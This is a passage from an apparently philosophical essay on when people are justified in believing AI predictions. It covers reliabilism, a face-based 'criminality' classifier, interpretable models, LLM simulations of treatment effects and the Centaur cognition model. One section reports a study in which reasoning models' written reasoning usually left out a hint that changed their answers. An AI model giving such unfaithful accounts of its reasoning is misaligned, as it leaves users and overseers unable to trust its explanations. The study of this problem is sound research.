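*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) adds that people may be unable to tell which of a system's many elements matter for a given output. Even if the friend could check every multiplication behind the 80%, he might not learn whether the figure depended on Ruth's salary or her languages.

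### Two views of justification

Durán contrasts two views of when a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output. On the transparency view, someone must show, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached the output, and the person must have reasons to believe that this is how it was reached. This doesn't require examining every step. For example, a method called LIME fits a simple model that approximates a complicated one on cases close to the one being explained. If a system predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and a headache counted towards the prediction and that the lack of fatigue counted against it.

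Durán's own view, computational reliabilism, is that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it was produced by a reliable algorithm, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time. The idea comes from a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes as a turning point in the study of justified belief. Reliabilists can easily explain why people who know nothing about the retina are justified in believing what they see in good light.

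When a system states probabilities, the natural counterpart of giving true outputs is to be calibrated over the relevant cases and to have enough resolution to be useful.

For Durán, a reliable algorithm has a good track record and would also be right about most of the appropriate cases that have not yet come up. He groups the evidence for reliability into three kinds of indicator.

| Kind of indicator | Examples | What the friend could ask |
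|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, careful handling of data, tests on unfamiliar data | How many people given 80% accepted? |
| Scientific practice | Use of established concepts, theories and expert knowledge | Do the inputs include what research has linked to moving abroad? |
| Social scrutiny | Debate, replication, trials by outsiders | Has anyone outside the company tested the system? |

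Durán's main example of success is BenevolentAI, a system that used known relations between genes, diseases and drugs to propose baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. Other researchers then argued that the drug could harm patients with weak immune systems, and the debate helped establish when doctors should rely on the proposal. Durán holds that good technical performance is necessary for justification but not enough without the other two requirements.

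These indicators are most useful in fields that already have good standards. Grote, Genin and Sullivan note in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that people still dispute how much judges should rely on risk scores, so a judge has no settled expert practice to follow. They suggest that computational reliabilism may assume the understanding of a model's standing that it is meant to provide. This is a fair criticism of the second and third indicators, but a judge could still ask for a track record.

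### A classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán compares the two views using a notorious case. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, which includes their original paper, Wu and Zhang (2016) reported that software could distinguish criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of whom they classed as criminals. Their best classifier, a neural network, classified 89.5% of the men correctly. Labelling every man a non-criminal would have been correct for about 61% of them.

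The network also had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.954. AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen criminal a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal. Durán mistakenly takes the figure to mean that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly. Suppose two criminals score 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-criminals score 0.5 and 0.1. The criminal has the higher score in three of the four possible criminal/non-criminal pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 on average. Halving all the scores would change their calibration but not the AUC, so a high AUC is not evidence that the scores are calibrated.

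It also does not show what share of the people a classifier flags are criminals. Wu and Zhang made this point themselves in reply to alarmed critics. They assumed that 0.36% of men are criminals and that the network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of other men. Among 10,000 men, it would flag about 32 of the 36 criminals and 697 of the 9,964 others, so only 4.4% of the men it flagged would be criminals. Wu and Zhang said they strongly opposed any practical use of their method.

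They also checked for overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of its training examples and fails on new ones. When they gave the same photographs random labels and retrained the classifiers, average accuracy fell to 48%. This is good evidence that the original high scores depended on the real labels. They concluded that only an intrinsic difference between the two sets of photographs could explain the original result.

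But the two sets of photographs could differ in ways unrelated to crime. Suppose all the criminals' photographs came from one camera and all the others from another. A classifier that detected the camera would be 100% accurate with the real labels. Random labels would put about half of each camera's photographs in each class, and accuracy would fall to about 50%. The test with random labels would therefore have given the same result whether the network had learned to detect criminals or cameras.

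To guard against this, Wu and Zhang removed the backgrounds, converted the images to grey and, in a further test, added visible noise to hide traces of particular cameras. The network was still right about 77% of the men, so cameras probably don't explain the whole result. But other differences between the sources would remain. The criminals' photographs were government identity portraits, while most of the others came from the websites of organisations such as estate agents and law firms. Critics thought the typical non-criminal faces that Wu and Zhang published were smiling slightly. Wu and Zhang's Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles, but found those faces more relaxed. Wu and Zhang also conceded that they couldn't control for social class, and that treating a conviction as proof of criminality was "a serious oversight".

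Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) showed in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* how easily a difference between photo sources can produce high accuracy. They trained a simple classifier to separate police photographs of arrested people from a public collection of faces, and it was 95.86% accurate on images held back for testing. They then ran it on 689 photographs from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction. It labelled 63% of these people criminal. The experiment imitated another study, which had reported 97% accuracy using police photographs. Bowyer and colleagues make the same objection to Wu and Zhang's work, because its labels also coincided exactly with the source of the photographs. They suggest that a more convincing test would use pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has a criminal record.

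They also doubt that there is any fact for such a classifier to match. Suppose the person training it has five photographs of one man, taken before he thought of committing a crime, after he decided to, after he did it, during his sentence and after his release, and must label each one. Labelling all five "criminal" assumes that he was born a criminal, while changing the label partway through assumes that his face changed at that point. The classifier therefore fails premise 3 of the argument for adopting a system's figure, as well as premise 1.

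Durán argues that computational reliabilism handles the case better. Someone could trace the whole calculation from the curve of a man's lip to the label "criminal" and still have no reason to think lips are related to crime. Citing the calculation to support its own result would be circular. A reliabilist can reject the classifier because it had no connection with research on crime and because a high score on these photographs did not make it reliable.

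Durán's verdict is right, but we can reach it without requiring a theory of crime. Nobody had tested the classifier on photographs in which the source and the label were independent, so its technical performance was unknown. The case is also less damaging to the argument for transparency than Durán suggests. It shows that following a calculation isn't enough to justify believing its result, but seeing part of how a system works can still give good reasons to doubt it. The critics came to suspect that the classifier was relying on smiles because they could look at the published faces. Knowing where the photographs came from helped even more, and didn't require looking inside the network.

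### The cases over which reliability is counted

The main objection to reliabilism is the generality problem. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree nearby. The process that produced her belief is an example of seeing, of recognising a tree by its leaves, and of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane). These kinds of process differ widely in reliability, so reliabilists need a general rule for which kind determines whether Smith is justified. Without one, they could pick whichever kind gives the answer they want. Conee and Feldman call the prospects of finding such a rule "worse than bleak".

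A similar question arises for an AI system. Even if we agree that the process is "believing what this system outputs", we still have to decide which inputs to include when we judge its reliability. The philosopher Buijsman, whose proposal Grote and colleagues summarise, argues that the range should be local. A system that recognises objects in images may be over 90% accurate on its test images, but its possible inputs also include random dots and vehicles lying on their sides. In one experiment, a system that recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions misidentified them in 97% of possible poses, and it mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Nearly every such system is unreliable over all possible inputs, so by that standard almost nobody could be justified in believing one, even about the ordinary images on which it does very well.

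Buijsman argues that we cannot avoid this by defining the process more narrowly, for example as "believing the system about upright vehicles", because a user who sees only the output does the same thing in every case and nothing in the user's thinking picks out the narrower process. If we instead divided the process wherever its reliability changes, we would end up with one process that contains only the correct outputs and another that contains only the errors, so every true belief would count as justified.

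Another proposal is to measure accuracy only in normal circumstances. For eyesight, these might be the conditions in which it evolved, but AI has no obvious counterpart. Training data may leave out normal cases, such as a stop sign with tape on it. Designers' intentions are also a poor guide, because designers may hope for too much or, as with the language model GPT-3, be surprised by how much a system can do. The everyday idea of what is normal is unreliable too. Some systems that classify faces by gender were right about 99% of white men but only about 65% of people in the group for which they did worst. All of these people have normal faces, so a single accuracy figure for normal faces would mislead us about most of them.

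Buijsman therefore proposes counting cases whose inputs are similar to those of the actual case and whose output or correct answer has similar content. The range of cases must also be large enough that success within it is not an accident.

Suppose a system predicts whether people will accept a job abroad. It predicts correctly for 95% of employees of large firms and 60% of freelancers. Its overall accuracy depends on how many of each it assesses.

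| Share of freelancers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91.5% |
| 50% | 77.5% |
| 90% | 63.5% |

Ruth works for a large firm. If we measured reliability over everyone, the prediction about her would become less reliable each time the company running the system signed up more freelancers, even though nothing about Ruth or the system had changed. If we count only people like her, reliability is 95% in every row.

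A system's accuracy can also depend on what it predicts. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 employees of large firms accept and 100 refuse. The system predicts that 100 people will refuse, and 75 of them do. It predicts that the other 900 will accept, and 875 of them do. It is right for 950 of the 1,000 people, or 95%. But only 75% of its predictions of refusal are right, so if it predicts that Ruth will refuse, the friend should use the 75% figure.

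Buijsman's proposal leaves open what counts as similar. If Ruth was a freelancer until last month, a measure that gives weight to her work history might place her closer to the group for which the system is 60% accurate. Someone has to choose the measure, much as someone has to choose a reference class. The friend should still ask for separate results for people like Ruth rather than rely on one overall figure. If he did not know which kind of worker she was and thought the two equally likely, he should give the system a 77.5% chance of being right about her.

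A system with a good success rate can also make rare but terrible errors. Humphreys argues that one grave mistake, such as identifying an innocent person as the suspect in a crime, can be enough reason to stop judging a system reliable, even if its success rate hardly changes. Durán, in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that we should first run the system again under similar conditions. The error may have been bad luck if it does not recur, but if it does, something is systematically wrong, and we should look for the indicator of reliability that was missing or unsuitable. This is sensible, but part of Humphreys's worry is about action more than belief. One error in 10,000 identifications barely lowers the probability that the next one is correct, but it may still be a good reason not to convict anyone on the system's identification alone.

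### What transparency adds in practice

If a system has an excellent track record on people like Ruth, the friend can be justified in believing its prediction without knowing how it works. But he will seldom have such a record to rely on, and some knowledge of the method can help make up for the lack of one.

Knowing how a prediction was made can reveal that a system relies on a bad proxy, a feature that happens to accompany the outcome in the data but may not elsewhere. Grote and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background. It would do well on any test set in which only the wolves stood in snow, but fail on a husky in snow. Someone who knew the classifier relied on snow could predict this failure. A system that predicts moves abroad might similarly rely on whether an applicant filled in a form in English, which would stop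 being informative if the firm made everyone use English forms.

A feature can also predict well and still be a bad basis for action. Durán discusses a system that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. The rating was statistically accurate because doctors had been giving these patients different care. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have removed the care that kept their risk low. Tests on past records would not have exposed the danger, since the prediction matched those records. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the risk score would have noticed the danger at once.

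Knowing a system's inputs also helps the friend judge whether a case is unusual. Suppose he knows that Ruth's father has fallen ill. Premise 5 requires that he have no evidence the system lacks, but he can't tell whether that is true unless he knows what information the system had. He should lower the 80% if the illness was not among the inputs, but if it was, lowering the figure would count the same fact twice. He could settle this with a list of inputs, even if the calculation remained opaque.

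People may need to know which inputs a prediction about them used in order to contest a decision based on it. Durán describes how NarxCare, a system that flags patients who may be misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because the records listed her pets' medicines under her name. To show that the system was wrong about her, she needed to know which prescriptions it had counted. Its average success rate, however good, would not have helped her do this.

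### Interpretable models

Methods such as LIME are meant to provide these benefits for systems that are otherwise opaque, but the explanations they produce are themselves models and can be wrong. Grote and colleagues cite studies in which leading methods disagreed, and others in which researchers deliberately fooled the methods. A user would therefore need evidence that both the explanation and the prediction were reliable.

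The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concludes that people who make important decisions should use interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. If a simple explanation always matched the opaque model, we could use the explanation in its place. Otherwise, the explanation sometimes misdescribes what the model did, and we may not know when. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its calculation is the explanation.

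A model of this kind for job offers could be a scorecard that starts everyone at 50%, adds 35 points for engineers and subtracts 35 for people who have refused a job abroad before. Ruth would get 50%. For each of the four groups in the earlier table of 800 offers, the scorecard's prediction is within 5 points of the share who accepted. The friend can easily see that it leaves out her father's illness, and Ruth can object if the firm has wrongly recorded a refusal.

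The usual objection to relying on simple models is that they are less accurate. For predictions about people's lives they are often only slightly less accurate, as the Fragile Families results showed, and in such cases an organisation needs a good reason to choose an opaque model. This argument is weaker where there are no past outcomes to fit a simple model such as a scorecard to, because a language model can still attempt a question that nobody has asked before. Researchers are experimenting on neural networks to work out their internal mechanisms, but Grote and colleagues think this work is too new to settle soon whether a given model is reliable.

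### A language model's stated reasons

A user can ask a language model to explain a prediction, but the explanation may not show how the prediction was made. For the figure of 80%, the explanation might cite the high salary, Ruth's lack of children and her ability to speak Norwegian. It is faithful if these facts influenced the figure in the way it describes. But a model can generate plausible reasons even if they played no part, because its training texts contain many good explanations of why people move abroad.

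In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option, and examined the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint. These were exam questions and the models are now old, so the percentages may not carry over to a current model's predictions about people. But the results show that detailed written reasoning can leave out something that changed the answer.

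The friend can test the stated reasons by changing the facts. If Ruth's salary is one of those reasons, he can enter a much lower figure and ask again, repeating each version several times because the answers vary. If the average prediction stays at 80%, the salary probably had little influence. If it drops to 55% when he changes only her name, the name matters, even though it wasn't among the stated reasons.

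A reason that fails this test can still be useful. If the reason given is that Ruth has a sister in Oslo, the friend can check whether she does and consider how much that would matter to her. He would then be relying on his own evidence about Ruth, so it would make no difference whether the sister had contributed to the 80% prediction.

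## Accurate prediction and understanding

When the friend enters a lower salary and asks again, he learns how the system's prediction depends on Ruth's salary, but not how her decision does. Learning that would take some understanding of Ruth. Understanding behaviour here means being able to say what would happen if things were different, and why. A system can predict behaviour accurately without giving anyone this ability, because it may rely on a pattern that disappears when someone changes the conditions.

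### A pattern that fails after an intervention

Suppose a firm offers 1,000 engineers jobs in Oslo and records who has taken a Norwegian course.

| | Engineers | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Took the course | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| Did not take it | 600 | 180 (30%) |

A model that gives engineers who took the course a 90% chance of accepting, and the others a 30% chance, is calibrated. It will keep predicting well as long as engineers choose for themselves whether to take the course. Suppose the firm instead sends all of the next 1,000 engineers on the course. The model gives each a 90% chance, so the firm expects 900 to accept. If the earlier engineers took the course because they already wanted to move, and the course changes nobody's mind, only 540 will accept, as before.

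The firm could have avoided this mistake by finding out why people who took the course accepted more often, or by assigning the course at random and comparing the two groups. Studying the model more closely would not have helped, because it consists of two percentages that are easy to understand but don't show whether the course makes any difference.

### Realistic answers and inaccurate effects

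Developers often test simulated people by checking how closely their answers match those of real people. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether models that do well on this check also predict treatment effects well.

Li and Ji used data from a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The original researchers had randomly assigned each person to one of 11 interventions or to a control group. One intervention told people how many scientists agree about climate change, and another had them write a letter to a future generation. Participants then reported their beliefs about climate change and their support for climate policies, and could do a task to have up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji put all three outcomes on 100-point scales.

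The researchers gave three small language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) a profile of each participant, covering age, education, possessions, politics and a few other facts. For people in an intervention group, they added the text of the intervention. For comparison, they fitted two simple regressions using the same facts.

| | Average error for individuals | Average error for treatment effects |
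|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Two regressions | 23.0 and 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models predicted individuals almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors on treatment effects were about twice as large. People's answers vary so much that a large error in the treatment effect can add little to the average individual error. If the answers of people who read a message are spread evenly between 20 and 80, predicting 50 for everyone misses by 15 points on average, and predicting 59 misses by 16.4. A model that is right about the control group but overestimates the message's effect by 9 points would therefore predict individuals only slightly worse.

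The comparison favours the regressions because Li and Ji fitted a separate one to the human answers in each experimental group, which gave them data on how people responded to every intervention. The language models had no such data when they received only the profile and the text. Unlike the language models, these regressions could not have predicted the effect of an untested intervention. The measured effects are also imprecise, since each group had only about 80 people per country on average. The results therefore do not show that regressions are the better tool for a new intervention. Still, a tester who looked only at errors in predicting individuals would have had little reason to suspect the larger errors in predicting effects.

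Choosing a prompt for its realism could make predictions of treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji compared prompts using 5,093 people from the control group, since a developer without experimental results would also have only untreated people to test on. The most realistic prompt gave the model the answers of six similar people from the same country and experimental group. It lowered every model's error in predicting individuals, but raised the error on treatment effects in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, Claude 3 Haiku's error on effects rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt had the model work out a person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before predicting an answer. It lowered the error on effects in 8 of 9 combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall, but did not consistently make the answers more realistic.

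Realism was also a poor guide to where the predictions would be accurate. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10. Two further experiments on climate messages, with 20,785 participants, showed no consistent relationship either.

The models also predicted a much stronger link between belief and action than people showed. Among the participants, the correlation between believing in climate change and earning trees was 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's predictions it was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with the six examples and 0.75 with the prompt about values. Li and Ji suggest that the models partly infer people's actions from their beliefs, and so miss the common gap between the two. This is plausible, but it can't explain most of the error, because the prompt that produced the strongest link also produced the most accurate predictions of the interventions' effects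 overall. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to infer attitudes and behaviour independently, its predicted effects on tree planting became less accurate for all three interventions they tried.

Li and Ji came closer to measuring understanding in another test, where they used a language model to rewrite the same three interventions to argue against climate action. GPT-4o-mini's predicted effects on attitudes generally moved in the right direction, but its predicted effects on tree planting followed no consistent pattern, so it apparently could not predict how the change in attitudes would affect behaviour.

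These results are compatible with GPT-4's success in predicting the results of the 70 American experiments that Ashokkumar and colleagues collected, since GPT-4 was much better at ranking those effects than at estimating their size. Those experiments also mostly measured survey answers, whereas Li and Ji used smaller models to predict effects in 62 countries, including effects on behaviour. A health agency that uses a model to shortlist messages should therefore not assume that the messages will affect vaccinations as much as they affect attitudes.

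### Predictions outside the range of past cases

Conditions can also differ from those in the training data without anyone intervening. Researchers usually test a predictor on a random sample of cases held back from the training data, but most of these will resemble cases that remain in it. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, examined what happens when the test cases are more extreme.

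In embedding regression, a language model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Researchers then fit a statistical model that predicts people's responses from these numbers. The method requires no theory of why people respond as they do.

One of Schlegelmilch and Dome's datasets contained descriptions of 777 diseases and people's ratings of their severity. When they held back a random third of the diseases, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was about 0.7. When they instead held back the third with the highest ratings, or in another test the third with the lowest, the predictions became badly wrong and even reversed the average trend.

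A second example shows that a high score on random cases may mean little. The researchers predicted brain activity during a task with 150 trials, using texts that contained only the trial number, such as "This is trial 1". When they held back a random third of the trials, the typical correlation was about 0.6. Brain activity changes gradually, so a model fitted to trials 41 and 43 can fill in trial 42 without information about what the person was doing. When the researchers instead held back the most extreme levels of activity, the correlation fell to about zero.

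To detect such failures, Schlegelmilch and Dome propose a measure they call the SD score. It compares predictions for the same cases when the model was fitted with them and without them:

SD score = (total error when the cases were held back) / (total error when they were included).

Suppose people rate three severe diseases at 80, 90 and 95. A model fitted to all the data predicts 75, 85 and 90, for a total error of 15. Fitted without these three diseases, it predicts 60, 50 and 45, which reverses their order and gives a total error of 110. The SD score is the second error divided by the first, 110/15, or about 7.3. A score near 1 would mean that leaving the diseases out made little difference to the error.

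An overfitted model will score above 1 even on ordinary new cases, so we should compare its score on extreme cases with its score on a random sample. Holding back the cases with extreme outcomes is also a harsh test, because a model fitted only to milder diseases has no high ratings in its training data. The embeddings also came from small, old language models. A current chatbot can draw on a great deal of text about severe diseases, so it may not fail in this way.

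The finding about random samples still applies to any predictor. If a firm offers Ruth three times her salary, and no past offer raised anyone's pay by more than a fifth, a predictor's good score on a random sample of past offers is little evidence that it will predict her answer correctly.

### Centaur and its critics

The most ambitious attempt to predict behaviour in new situations is Centaur, which did worse than GPT-4.1 in the Columbia study. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it by training the language model Llama 3.1 on 160 psychology experiments written out as text (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). The data contained over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Many were simple decisions, such as choosing repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out.

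The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. For each choice, Centaur used the person's earlier choices in the experiment to assign a probability to each option. Its score was the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the option the person chose. The table converts each score into a typical probability, e^(−score), so higher numbers mean better predictions.

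| Test | Centaur | Llama before this training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar game with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options where similar experiments had two | 66% | 54% | 38% |

In the second test, participants looked for treasure by magic carpet, while the training data had only a version with spaceships. Centaur also predicted answers to logical reasoning problems better than Llama did, although the training data contained no such problems. Centaur did predict behaviour in new situations, but the tasks still resembled laboratory experiments, and it usually had the person's earlier choices as input.

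Prediction is much easier when we know a person's earlier choices. Suppose a man chooses between two slot machines 100 times. He picks the left one 55 times in a row and then, after it stops paying, picks the right one 45 times. A rule that predicts he will repeat his last choice is right 98 times out of 99. But if we let the rule play by itself, starting on the left machine, it will pick that machine forever. The rule doesn't explain why he switched, which is what a psychologist would want to know.

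In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) therefore ran Centaur by itself, feeding its own choices back to it. In a game where the better slot machine changed halfway through, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. This evidence is indirect, because they compared Centaur with a standard mathematical model of learning and not with people. In another game, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people did in the same game, so the result seems to depend on the measure used.

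Other critics suspect that Centaur relies on shortcuts. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested it on altered versions of four tasks. One version removed the instructions, and another replaced them with an order always to choose the option labelled J. If Centaur had followed this order, it should have predicted people's choices very poorly, but it still predicted them better than the specialised models did on all four tasks. Even when given only the sequence of choices, Centaur beat those models on two tasks. It did best with the original text, however, so it was making some use of the rest of the text.

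Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the suspicion more widely, using smaller models trained on the same data. Across 27 experiments, removing the instructions reduced these models' accuracy only slightly. But when the researchers also replaced what participants had seen and been told with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than guessing. This replacement accounted for 75.7% of the accuracy the models lost when given only the choices and a minimal instruction. The models were therefore using more than the sequence of choices. However, the vague texts were unlike anything in the training data, and that unfamiliarity may itself have reduced accuracy, so the figure may overstate the effect of the missing information.

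Research by Oh and Gobet also found that training on human choices helped much less with new experiments. On familiar experiments, all 14 of their trained models beat the best model without this training, but only three did so on 18 new experiments.

A more basic objection is that Centaur would not explain the mind even if its predictions were perfect. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues argue that successful prediction does not imply successful explanation. They also found that Centaur could do things no person can. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a repost of a report in *Science*, it recalled up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and it could be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond. Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and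 an analogue clock, which agree on the time but work differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar point, that comparing outputs alone cannot distinguish a system that thinks as people do from one that does not.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that a theory of the mind should rule some things out. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall the longer one waits. But if researchers trained Centaur on invented data in which this happened, it would probably learn to predict that too. Its success on real data therefore doesn't explain why human memory fades. This is a strong objection to calling Centaur a theory, though Binz and colleagues do not quite call it one. They describe turning the model into a unified theory of cognition as the next step. Binz and colleagues had not answered questions about Liu and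 Ding's findings when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

The researchers' best answer to the charge that Centaur explains nothing is an example in their original paper. In an experiment, people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had each rated good or bad. A language model produced the explanation that people choose the product with more good ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers wrote this rule as a formula, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the formula did not. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings, apparently because a more reliable expert had rated it good. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the formula's score improved from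 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5.

Unlike Centaur, the new formula is short enough to understand. Anyone can use it to work out what would happen if the best expert changed a rating, and why. This explanation did not come from Centaur, but the researchers used Centaur to find where their first one was wrong. The improved formula is still a hypothesis about what people do in one kind of task, and a new experiment could test it by varying the ratings.

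Binz and his collaborators have since described a dataset 3.5 times as large in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). They found that instruction tuning and other later stages of training make language models worse at predicting people's choices, and that the decline is larger in newer models. More capable assistants will therefore not necessarily predict people better.

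### Whether prediction is enough

Much of the dispute about Centaur comes from a difference in aims. Bowers and his colleagues want theories that explain behaviour, while someone planning an experiment may only want to know what participants will do. Namazova and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely useful although it does not model how they fold. If prediction and explanation are separate aims, failing at one is no reason to reject a system that succeeds at the other. The friend could believe the 80% figure for Ruth without a theory of why people emigrate.

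Prediction and understanding are separate aims only while conditions stay the same. An electric clock and a wind-up clock may agree for years, but the electric one stops in a power cut. A person needs to know how the clocks work to tell in advance which one to believe, because their track records are the same. Similarly, Centaur's ability to recall 256 digits didn't matter in experiments that never tested long lists, but it would matter to someone using Centaur to design a memory test.

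The philosopher Emily Sullivan, who worked with Grote on reliability, argues that our understanding is usually limited by weak evidence for the link between a model and the thing it is about, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than by the model's opacity. On this view, making a system like Centaur less opaque would not be enough for us to understand people through it. A neural network that classifies skin cancers can help us understand them because medical research already connects a mole's appearance with the disease. A network that predicts sexual orientation from photographs of faces has no comparable support, so even if it scores highly, we can't be sure what it has found.

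The Norwegian course supports Sullivan's view. The model was completely transparent, but the firm gained no understanding from it because no evidence showed that the course caused anyone to accept. Evidence from a randomised trial would have helped, unlike more detail about the model. Opacity can still hinder understanding, since researchers need some idea of what a model relies on before they can look for evidence that the same thing matters to people. With Centaur, researchers could see which choices it predicted well, and this was enough to suggest a better formula.

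One could reply that understanding is unnecessary if the predictions are good enough. From a system that correctly predicted the result of every possible intervention, the firm could learn that the course has no effect, and Ruth's friend could learn what she would do at any salary. By changing one fact at a time, he could also find out which facts made a difference, and so learn a good deal about why. Such a system would seem to provide everything that matters for deciding what to believe.

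This is right about the imaginary system, but nobody could establish from past results alone that a real system was like that. Even 20 yes-or-no facts about a person and an offer have more than a million combinations, and testers could try only a small fraction of them. To believe the system's predictions in untested cases, we would need a reason to think that what worked in the tested cases would work there too. Knowing why people behaved as they did in the tested cases is one of the best reasons.

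Having such a system is also different from understanding people oneself. Someone who can only ask it questions may not know which ones to ask. The firm would learn that the course has no effect only if it thought to ask about the course. Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett, whose work Bickley discusses, warn that AI can create "illusions of understanding", in which people think they understand more than they do because the output looks insightful. A correct forecast with a fluent explanation could easily give the friend this illusion.

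### When belief requires understanding

A good track record is enough reason to believe predictions about repeated cases of a kind that testers have scored. If the firm keeps making the same sort of offer to the same sort of engineer, its personnel office can believe a calibrated model without knowing why people accept. The office should keep scoring the predictions, because conditions may change without anyone noticing. If the acceptance rate among people given an 80% chance of accepting falls to 60% over several months, the office has a good reason to stop believing the 80% figure, even if it can't explain the fall.

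A record of accurate predictions can also give people reason to believe a system about the effects of interventions. Suppose a firm has tested 50 changes to the wording of its job offers in randomised trials, and a system accurately predicted the effect of each one beforehand. The firm then has good reason to believe the system's prediction about another change of wording. It would have much less reason if the system had only predicted who would accept an offer, or if the next change was to offer a four-day week.

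Predictions about a new kind of intervention or an unfamiliar situation need more support than a record on other cases. The firm can run a small trial to find out what a four-day week does, even if nobody knows why. Another option is to understand why people act as they do well enough to judge whether the old pattern will continue. A trial is usually more convincing, but it is little help to the friend, who cannot make Ruth the offer twice. If the firm tells her she can work from home for the first six months, which no past offer included, he needs to know why she was hesitating. The change may well make her accept if she was worried about leaving her father, but it will probably make little difference if she dislikes the work itself.

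## What would make a prediction about a desire true

Ruth may be hesitating because of her father or because of the work, and which it is depends partly on what she wants. The friend could ask the AI system, which might give an 80% probability that she wants to live in Oslo. Before he adopts this figure, he needs to know what fact would make it right or wrong, and there are at least three candidates.

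### Choices, stated wants and considered desires

"Ruth wants to live in Oslo" can mean that she will choose to live there if she gets the chance. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. The sentence can also mean that she will say she wants to live there if someone asks, which is a stated want. Or it can mean that she would endorse living there if she knew the relevant facts and had thought carefully about it, which we can call a considered desire.

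What a person chooses, what she says she wants, and what she would want if she knew more may all differ. If Ruth signs only because of her debts, she may tell her colleagues that she would rather stay at home. But if she knew how much she would enjoy the work and how well her father would manage without her, she might be glad to go.

| What "wants" means | What would check the prediction | What can go wrong |
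|---|---|---|
| She will choose it | Whether she signs | Debt, habit or impulse may decide the choice |
| She will say she wants it | Her answer to the question | The answer may depend on the wording, her mood or a false belief |
| She would endorse it after informed reflection | Usually nothing that happens | Nobody observes the reflection |

Testers can build a track record for predictions of choices and stated wants by comparing them with what people do and say. Nearly all the tests of digital twins and simulated polls compare predictions with stated answers, while those using the money games and the Dutch births data compare them with what people did. Predictions of considered desires, meaning what people would want if they had more facts and more time to think, have no ordinary track record. People decide with the facts and time they have, so there is hardly ever an outcome to compare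 these predictions with.

Asking Ruth a year later whether she is glad she moved is a poor substitute for comparing her life in Oslo with the one she would have had at home. The year will have changed her tastes and friendships, and she still won't know how it would have gone had she stayed. Her answer will be a new statement of what she wants, made after living only one of the two lives.

### One pattern of choices, three different desires

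Perhaps we could work out what someone really wants by observing enough of their choices. Researchers who try this often use a noisy-choice model, in which people tend to pick what they want but sometimes slip. The probability of choosing option A over option B is

P(A) = exp(β·u(A)) / (exp(β·u(A)) + exp(β·u(B))).

Here u(A) is the utility of A, meaning how much the person wants it, and β measures how closely choices follow wants. If β is 0, the person chooses at random. If it is large, she nearly always picks what she wants more, and if it is negative, she tends to pick what she wants less. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β·u(A)) gives

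P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(u(A) − u(B)))),

so the probability depends only on β multiplied by the gap in utility.

Suppose Ruth stays late at the office on 73% of Fridays and goes home on time on the rest. The formula gives 73% whenever the product is 1.

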